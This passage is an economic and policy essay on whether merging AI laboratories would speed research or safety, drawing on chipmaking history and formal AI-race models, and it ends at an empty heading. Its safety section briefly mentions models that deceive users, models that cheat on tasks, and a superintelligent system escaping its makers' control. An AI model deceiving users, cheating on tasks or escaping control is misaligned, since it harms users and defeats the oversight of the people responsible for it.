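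These numbers depend on the model. Irwin and Klenow's first method gave very uncertain estimates of how much companies learned from rivals, and their second, which produced the 0.3 figure, probably overstates that learning somewhat. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found a similar pattern in EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Most learning was internal, but a significant amount came from rivals at home and abroad. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* estimates smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for companies making several products at once.

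For a program meant to last decades, it matters more whether experience with one generation of technology helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a significant benefit in only two of the seven DRAM generations, whereas Gruber found that learning carried over widely in EPROMs. If little carries over, a newcomer can start almost level with the leaders whenever the technology changes. Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 and led it within about ten years.

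*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work to raise the share of good chips, not to production volume. It also concludes that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process from the site that developed it. At IBM, by contrast, plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared the causes of faulty chips, and both improved. A single management can spread what its sites learn, but it has to organise the exchange. A merger that moved researchers to a new site could lose some of their know-how.

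### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976 Japan's trade ministry organised five competing companies into an association to develop very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, the next generation of chips. The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Over four years the project cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, a history by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

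The companies and a state laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory, which worked on problems they all faced, such as making purer silicon and drawing finer lines on it. Two rival groups, one formed by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba, did the work that was closer to saleable products. The project ended in 1980, and the companies went back to competing in all areas.

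By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for memory chips, and Intel had stopped making DRAM. SHMJ's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* calls the joint laboratory a great success but says the project became a major cause of trade friction with the United States. It is hard to say how much of Japan's rise the project caused, because the state telephone company, NTT, was running its own chip program and gave its designs and production methods to other Japanese companies, which would have helped them even without the project.

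The evidence on learning is mixed too. In an earlier study, Finan and Amundsen estimated that American and Japanese makers of one DRAM generation both began in 1978 with 2 percent of their chips working. By 1982 the Japanese had reached 39 percent and the Americans 26 percent. But across all seven generations, Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others. The project may have given its members better tools at the start without helping them learn faster afterwards.

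### Sematech

American chipmakers responded with a consortium of their own. Fourteen companies founded Sematech in 1987, three years after Congress relaxed antitrust rules for joint research. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid nearly half. Sematech worked on the machines and methods for making chips. It could not design or sell chips itself, and its members continued to compete with their own products. More than half of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from the members for six to 30 months.

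Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether the consortium led its members to do more research or to share research they would have done anyway. They compared members with other American chip companies before and after 1987. Membership seemed to lower research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members in their sample. They took the drop as a sign that members had stopped duplicating each other's work.

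The saving is much less certain than it appears from that figure. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in the earlier study's reported results. When they corrected them and added more companies and years, the estimates still pointed to somewhat lower spending, but they varied widely with the method and the sample. Lower spending could also mean that members were trying fewer ideas. Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether there was an effect on productivity, because it fluctuated too much at individual companies.

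The members' choices are better evidence. After the federal subsidy ended in 1996, the companies paid more into Sematech than they had before, so they must have thought it worth the money. But three members had left by 1993, complaining that the consortium had drifted from developing advanced processes to giving grants to equipment makers. Smaller companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

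American chipmakers recovered in the years after Sematech's founding, but other changes may also have helped. The dollar fell, Washington reached a trade agreement with Japan, and demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies made well. Sematech's research was also mostly short-term. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of its research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

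### Two decades of extreme ultraviolet light

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which every leading AI chip depends on, is a much stronger example of persistence. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon by shining light through a pattern, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors.

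Few people believed in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at first. According to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), when the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented early results in 1986, his audience doubted he had made an image at all. That same year, reviewers of a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories researchers to the US government said nobody would ever need to print such small features. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

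The Department of Energy funded EUV research at its national laboratories until the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel led the creation of a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to keep the laboratories working. The consortium began as a three-year program and ran for six (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008). Europe and Japan started their own consortia. In 1999 EUV LLC admitted ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines that had begun as a laggard in the industry (Works in Progress, *How ASML took over the world*).

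ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, but their light was too weak for factory use. In 2012 the company was short of cash, and its three main customers invested in it, with Intel committing $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, ASML's head of research, had predicted mass production by 2006. He later admitted at a workshop that his prediction was off by 13 years, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's own history.

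This history supports both sides of the argument about consolidation. ASML kept a team on the problem from 1997 until it succeeded, even while experts predicted failure, and a company that gave up in 2005 would have wasted most of what it had learned. But no single funder stayed that long. The Energy Department withdrew, EUV LLC closed in 2004, and the Pentagon's research agency ended its lithography program in 2005. The work survived because a new sponsor appeared each time. If the Energy Department had been the only possible sponsor, as a government with a single AI program might be, its budget cut could have ended EUV research in the United States.

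Competition also determined the choice of method. A single national program that followed expert opinion in 1997 would probably have spent its money on X-rays or electron beams. IBM and NTT eventually gave up on X-rays, and Nikon gave up on electron beams. This is the danger behind Nelson's case for parallel paths. Engineers also found ways to print smaller features with the older ultraviolet machines, so the industry could keep advancing until EUV was ready. The older method was slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a chip that takes 34 lithography steps on the older machines needs nine with EUV.

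### Learning the wrong thing

Long experience can trap an organisation in a method. Canon and Nikon led the world in lithography in the mid-1990s, and both put years of work into technologies that failed. In 2002 they joined a Japanese EUV association that had the ministry's support and included nearly all the country's main chip companies. The following year, observers were already describing Japan as trying to catch up. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

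Politics contributed to the defeat of the Japanese lithography companies. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to them, and the consortium's former head later said that this had prevented robust competition. ASML also benefited from access to the American laboratories' research. Its monopoly is therefore poor evidence that one company was bound to win because it had learned the most.

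The monopoly now exposes the whole industry to a production failure at one company. Sirois reported in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (2026) that ASML has sold all the EUV machines it can make through 2028. Its newest model costs up to $400 million, and chipmakers can't buy an equivalent elsewhere, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). If a fire or a faulty component stopped production, the shortage would affect every AI company, however many there were.

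Replacing such a supplier takes a long time. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use the late 2030s as the starting point for estimating when China will make EUV machines commercially. China has a strong incentive to move faster because it can't buy ASML's machines, and in October 2026 it was advertising a breakthrough. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was not convinced that China had come close.

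Publicly funded chip programs have also failed, even long-lived ones. The Soviet state owned its country's whole chip industry and supported it for decades. From the 1960s, its electronics ministry told engineers to copy American chips. They became skilled at copying but stayed years behind, because each design was out of date by the time a factory had mastered it. In China, the chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin started in 2017 with local government backing and plans to invest nearly $20 billion. It collapsed within four years without making chips for sale.

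### What AI laboratories would gain by pooling

AI companies don't make thousands of identical units, so the learning curve for chips doesn't apply directly to them. An AI laboratory accumulates knowledge of which methods work, along with the computing power, data and people needed to find better ones. A merger would affect each of these differently.

A combined program would have the computing power to train a much larger model than any one company can, but the size of the final training run may matter less than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations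 to train. That many operations would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, about a month. The leading companies can afford a run of that size without merging.

They could still use more computing power for experiments, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is research computing power. In this model, doubling computing power alone makes progress about 37 percent faster, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast.

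In this model, size alone brings no advantage. Five equal laboratories that merged would make five times the progress of one, the same total they make separately if they never repeat each other's work. A merger can therefore help only by ending duplication and secrecy. If AI laboratories learned from rivals at the rate DRAM makers did, each of the five would have at most 44 percent of the knowledge a merged program would have, so the gain could be large. The true share is probably higher, because some Chinese developers seem to be only a few months behind the American leaders, and ideas must be spreading quickly for them to keep up.

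Larger experiments may also reveal things that small ones miss. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods do little good, or even harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. A merged program could test more ideas at full size. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each other's work they now duplicate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a laboratory divides its computing power, which would help answer this.

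Pooling the companies' data would add less than the combined amount of it, because they already train on much of the same public text. The valuable data is what each company keeps private, such as specially written problems, records of how people use its models, and notes on failed experiments. Those notes may be the most useful to share, since companies rarely publish them and rivals can waste months repeating the same experiments. Customers may object to a government program having their conversations, because they gave them to one company.

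Staff know things that aren't written down. Executives at Sematech's member companies said that its technology spread most easily from person to person. Researchers already take some of this knowledge with them when they change employers, but they can't discuss everything with former colleagues, as they could after a merger. A merger would work less well if many of the best people refused to join, which is a real possibility for a secret government program, or if those who joined all came to favour the same approach.

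Each of these gains would speed up work on capability as well as safety. A merged program that learned twice as fast and used all of that gain to build stronger models would leave less time to work out how to control them. Its managers would have to choose to use the gain to proceed more cautiously.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google has tried such a merger on a small scale. It started the research group Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. For nine years Google owned both groups but they had separate management, and each trained its own large language models on Google's computers.

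The separation could waste computing power. In the spring of 2022, a DeepMind study built around a model called Chinchilla showed that companies were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Within about a week, Google researchers announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. By Chinchilla's rule of thumb, a model of that size should have been trained on more than ten times as much text as PaLM was. Google had spent a great deal of computing power on a design that its other laboratory had just shown to be inefficient.

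OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to pool their researchers and computing power. The combined lab announced its first joint model, Gemini, in December 2023. The early versions did not put Google clearly ahead of OpenAI, but by 2025 Gemini models were at or near the top of many public comparisons.

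The merger probably helped by ending duplication of the PaLM kind, but Google also greatly increased its spending over the same period, and nobody can know what the two groups would have achieved separately. The merger is weak evidence that consolidation encourages patience, because Google merged the groups to catch up with a competitor. The groups also already shared an owner, computers and customers. Combining OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be much harder because they have different owners and very different ideas about safety.

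### Whether safety research benefits in the same way

Safety researchers need long-term access to the strongest models. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". A researcher studying how models deceive their users learns little from a model too weak to deceive anyone. In a consolidated program, every safety researcher could work on the best model available, and a team could follow the same problem through several generations of models without its employer running out of money or falling behind.

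Duplication is also a weaker reason to merge safety work than to merge capability work. A company loses less by publishing a way to detect deception than by publishing a way to train a stronger model, so rivals can share many safety findings without merging. Some repetition is worth funding because a second laboratory that repeats a safety test with its own methods may find a mistake in the first one's work, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser.

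Chipmaking and AI safety differ most in the feedback they provide. An engineer in a chip factory learns within weeks whether a change has raised the share of working chips, and can try again. Some safety work is similar, because researchers can count how often a model helps with a forbidden request or cheats on a task, change its training, and count again. A long-lived team should get steadily better at such problems. The worst failures allow no such practice, because nobody can let a superintelligent system escape repeatedly to find out which safeguards work.

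It is also unclear how much safety knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next. A method that lets people check a model's reasoning may stop working when the next model reasons in a form they can't read. If safety research resembles DRAMs, where Irwin and Klenow found little carryover between generations, more than EPROMs, where Gruber found more, years of experience will count for less than supporters of a long-lived program hope. A stable team might also become too attached to the method it knows best, as Canon and Nikon did. Those companies discovered their mistake when customers bought a rival's machines, but a single AI program would have no domestic rival to show that another method worked better.

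## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety spending

A domestic rival can show a laboratory that its method is wrong, but it can also push the laboratory into racing, which means going faster than it would alone because someone else might finish first. The usual fear is that racing laboratories will cut their safety investment, the money, computing power, staff and time they devote to making a system safe rather than more capable. Economists and philosophers have modeled this mathematically since 2013. In most of the models, one developer would move more carefully than two. The results differ on whether five developers would be worse than two, and on whether competitors could slow down together without merging.

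### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

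Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

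With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. When there are more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking fewer precautions. A single team would take every precaution, since the only drawback of precautions in this model is a lower chance of winning.

The results change when teams learn how capable they are. These probabilities of disaster come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set to 0.5. Taking risks matters more than skill when *µ* is low, and less when it is high.

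| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams (%) | *µ* = 1, five teams (%) | *µ* = 5, two teams (%) | *µ* = 5, five teams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 56 | 72 | 3 | 1 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 | 10 | 22 |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In one case in the table, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

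Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would usually be to encourage mergers. They also suggested reducing enmity through shared discoveries and common aims, which would leave the teams separate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model does not explain why the teams invest in the race. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real laboratories can watch one another and revise their choices.

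### Whether a third rival makes it worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two could be the worst number of competitors. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Only the loosest restrictions matter for safety, so a more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one who most wants to win.

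If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, a developer's gain from slightly loosening its restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This figure falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. It is zero for a single developer, so Polborn still finds one developer safer than several.

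This result depends on all the players facing the same unknown danger point. A fifth player who is no more reckless than the other four then adds no risk, as in the earlier example of programs that would all go wrong in the same circumstances. If laboratories can also cause accidents independently, each new laboratory adds a chance of disaster that Polborn did not count.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

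They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When more firms compete, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, explained in an article from the school (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe its rivals caused, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

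An invented example shows how a firm can rationally stay in a race that it expects to lose from. Suppose four firms are racing and the chance of doom is 40 percent. If doom occurs, each firm loses 100. Otherwise, one of the four wins a prize of 100, and each is equally likely to win. Each firm's expected result is 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. If one firm quits and the other three race on with a 38 percent chance of doom, the firm that quit expects −38. It therefore does better by staying in, even though it would prefer that there were no race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, from the theory of investment under uncertainty, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms rush to deploy at an expected loss.

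The critical number matters for policy because it determines whether giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, raises or lowers the risk of doom. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms they also lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number they raise it. A government subsidy might therefore help if there are two laboratories but do harm if there are ten. It is hard to tell whether the five American developers are above or below the critical number, because that depends on how much each of them values winning and fears disaster.

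Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can help in some circumstances, but so can adding a cautious public developer. A government project that put safety first would offer a safer route to AGI and could lead private firms to be more careful. This is an argument for adding a program, provided it is cautious, because a public laboratory ordered to beat China would only add another competitor to the race.

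### The price of a month's delay

Neither of those models indicates how large the effect might be. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper studies a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

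A catastrophic failure or loss of control caused by any one laboratory would destroy the value of all of them. Gan measures this danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Delay affects this risk in two opposite ways. It gives safety researchers more time to learn, and in Gan's main case a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. But a slower laboratory spends more months running models that are already dangerous. Each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard when the first effect is larger.

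A laboratory in this model accepts one more month of delay only if slowing everyone by a month would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of laboratories. The discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent, is how much less money is worth for each month it is delayed. *κ* (kappa) measures how much a head start helps a laboratory win commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*κ*, so with *κ* at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. *π* is the prize for leadership as a share of the laboratories' total value at the end, including the prize.

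The formula follows from what a laboratory gains and loses by waiting. By waiting a month, it loses *r* because its profits come later, and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because a rival is more likely to win the prize. If all the laboratories slowed by a month, they would lower the cumulative hazard by *V*, but one that slows alone lowers it by only *V*/*N*. It therefore waits only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the formula.

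Part of the hurdle comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A laboratory that slows down makes all its rivals safer too, but it counts only the benefit to itself, which turns *r* into *Nr*. The rest comes from the contest for the prize. A month's head start is valuable to one laboratory but worth nothing to the industry as a whole, because somebody will win the prize anyway.

Gan's main case has three laboratories and a prize worth three times what each would be worth without it, so *π* is 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. For a single developer, *N* − 1 is zero, so the contest term drops out and the hurdle is 0.25 percent. Three competing laboratories would therefore refuse a one-month delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.05 (5 percent in Gan's units), while a single developer would accept one that lowered it by only 0.003.

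A common rule, which limits speed or imposes a safety duty equally on every developer, has the same effect here as a single developer. In Gan's version, the rule gives all the laboratories the same research share, set at the level that is best for them jointly. No laboratory gains or loses a head start, and the choice of share accounts for the full reduction in hazard.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
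|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, or a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, then chose *κ* so that the model produced that result. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and Gan calculated only how far the other arrangements would depart from it.

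The results depend heavily on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for three laboratories is 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although the survey questions were not specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

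It is also uncertain which of the two forces matters more. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes the hazard externality first. Racing this fast requires both forces, because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger reacts more strongly to every reward for speed. In the lower-hazard case, the externality has the larger effect on average.

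Gan's main version also assumes that adding a laboratory does not make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may spend a smaller share on research as their number grows. In his calculations, total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five.

The slow pace under a common rule would look strange in practice. Laboratories would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research for almost six years. Gan assumes that their total computing power keeps doubling every six months, so it would grow about 2,900-fold in that time. Companies would probably not build so many data centres if they could hardly use them to improve their models. A rule that allowed a delay of at most 12 months is easier to imagine. It would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and lower the risk from 75 percent to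 47 percent.

### One careful laboratory and one common rule

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all would. Suppose one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research to the share that a common rule would set. The other two cut their shares only from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the first laboratory instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the others barely react and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68 percent.

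The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals speed up if it is small enough. In both models, a binding rule is more attractive to companies than unilateral restraint. This could explain why the heads of some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster, since a common rule would let each of them slow down without falling behind.

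Gan also finds that more safety research is not enough on its own. If all three laboratories raise their safety spending from 5 percent of their computing power to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 percent to 54 percent. The risk would fall further if they kept the same pace, but they respond by raising their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk is about 4 percent. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it does not limit speed.

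A single developer and three developers under a common rule face the same hurdle, which weakens the case for a merger. If the aim is only to stop domestic racing, the rule would be enough, and the country would keep three laboratories as insurance. A merger is more useful if the government can't enforce the rule, because each laboratory would gain by secretly going faster. The government might find it easier to control one organisation than to catch a cheat among several.

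### Why publishing everything would end the race

Gan found another way to slow the laboratories without merging them. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same knowledge and reach each new stage together. None can gain a head start, so there is no longer a race.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When findings are private, a laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only its own losses from the extra danger. When findings are public, its work speeds up the whole industry. With three equal laboratories, extra effort by one brings forward every laboratory's arrival, including its own, by only a third as much as if all three had made that effort, and it adds a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, the hurdle returns to 0.25 percent.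 Ending the contest without removing the externality would leave it at 0.75 percent.

This argument holds only if laboratories publish all their work immediately. A laboratory that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that hides its best work has a reason to race ahead on that work. Releasing a model's weights is not enough, because a company can still keep the research behind the model secret.

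The larger problem is that foreign rivals could use everything the laboratories published. Gan studies competition within one country and leaves these rivals out. He also assumes that the danger is an AI with the wrong goals. If the main fear is instead that someone will use AI to build a biological weapon, publishing every discovery could raise the risk while slowing the race.

### Rivals who hold each other back

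In Gan's model, a laboratory picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, which makes restraint possible without a merger or a government rule.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could stand for the progress of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and that risk does not fall as the leading firm gets further ahead of the threshold. "Pacing" means staying level with the threshold.

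A firm's profit rises at rate *α* as its own capability grows and falls at rate *β* as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

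With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle range of effective hazard runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leading firm considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms can stay safe permanently, and both prefer that. Whether the firms race at a given level of danger can therefore depend on what each expects the other to do.

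When the danger is low, the firms always race. This may still be harmful because they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. They could race at a level of risk that shareholders would accept for the sake of growth but that is far too high for everyone else. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because laboratories often use their newest models internally before the public sees them, and a firm can use that delay to cheat. If a model stays secret for *L* months, a cheating firm can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, where *g* is the slower pace as a fraction of full speed. With *g* at 0.5, six months of secrecy give the cheating firm a lead of three months of work at full speed. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can break down if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest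 placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that each side would find out about cheating sooner.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot punish a rival who cuts corners. When firms compete repeatedly, each can threaten to race if the other does, and that threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. Laboratories that release several models a year are competing repeatedly for now. The last stretch before AGI may be more like a single choice, because a firm that gets there first might have little to fear from retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" less stable.

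Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so their work does not show whether five could manage the same restraint. Restraint would probably be harder with five, since one defector could lead the others to defect and each firm would have four rivals to watch.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Laboratories also compete over when to release a model they have already built. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can either release their AI now or test it privately and release it later. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, and its release also shows the rival whether the technology is safe.

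Two competing firms may release a technology too early because each fears that the other will. In some cases, both would wait if each were sure the other would. But competition can also make them wait longer than would earn them the most together. If private tests reveal little, each firm may prefer to let its rival release first and discover the problems. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the typical mistake changes from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the danger is so great that neither firm would release in any case.

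Choi and colleagues also examine a single firm, whose timing is right for society only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the possible benefit. A merged company that took half the benefits of AI but would pay for only a hundredth of a catastrophe would be too eager to release, even with no competitor. A merger removes the fear of a rival's release but doesn't fix this problem, which calls for liability rules or a public owner that cares about the whole loss.

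In the model, a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it after one period. This assumption is more realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a system that has escaped its makers' control.

### An experiment with paired players

All these results describe what calculating, self-interested players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited through Prolific, an online service for research studies. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant.

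In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, which were shared in a tie.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. At the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and could each expect about 5 units of the prize, compared with 50 each if both always chose Safe.

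Participants often chose Unsafe even at the highest level of risk. The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before the experiment. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and those more willing to gamble in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose it.

The clearest of the other patterns was that participants copied their opponents. When a participant was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

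The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A lead did not seem to make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

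The experiment supports the idea that one company's risky move encourages another's, but it gives little information about how many programs a country should have. Every race had two players, so the results can't be compared with those for a single developer or a group of five. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, which is the source of the hazard externality. The players were members of the public in a short game, and they didn't have boards, safety teams or years to think.

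### What the models leave out

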